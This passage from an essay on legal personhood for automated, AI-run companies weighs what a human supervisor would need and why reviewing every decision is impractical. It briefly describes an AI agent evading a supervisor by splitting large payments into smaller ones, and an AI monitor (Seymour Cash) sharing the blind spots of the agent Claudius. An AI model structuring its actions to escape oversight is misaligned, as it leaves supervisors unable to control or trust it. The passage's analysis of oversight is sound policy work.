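Existing law allows legal persons without owners. A charitable foundation has no shareholders, and in 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. But a foundation has trustees, and the river has two human guardians who speak for it. These examples suggest that the law can dispense with owners more easily than with someone to act and answer for the entity.

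It is less clear how much the people behind companies restrain them. The company that ran the Herald of Free Enterprise had a full set of directors and managers, but the disaster still left a responsibility gap. DuPont's managers could all be sued, yet they kept using PFOA. They did still have to consider what the company's lawyers and doctors would think, and an automated company might not have any lawyers or doctors.

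Merely requiring a human being would add little, as Bayern's company with thousands of powerless members shows. An owner could pay a stranger a small fee to be the administrator of a hundred automated companies. To be useful, that person would need to know what the software was doing, be able to stop it, and stand to lose something if they failed to. Delaware's draft meets the first two conditions by giving the member logs and the power to dissolve the company, and it meets the third to a limited extent. Sturzenegger's human supervision could meet all three conditions or none, depending on the law's wording.

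Even a conscientious supervisor could not review every decision. If an automated company made 10,000 decisions a day and the supervisor spent one minute on each, an eight-hour day would cover 480, slightly less than 5 per cent. The supervisor could check only the largest payments, but an agent could avoid attention by splitting a large payment into small ones. Another AI could check the rest if it did not share the first one's blind spots, but Seymour Cash did share Claudius's.
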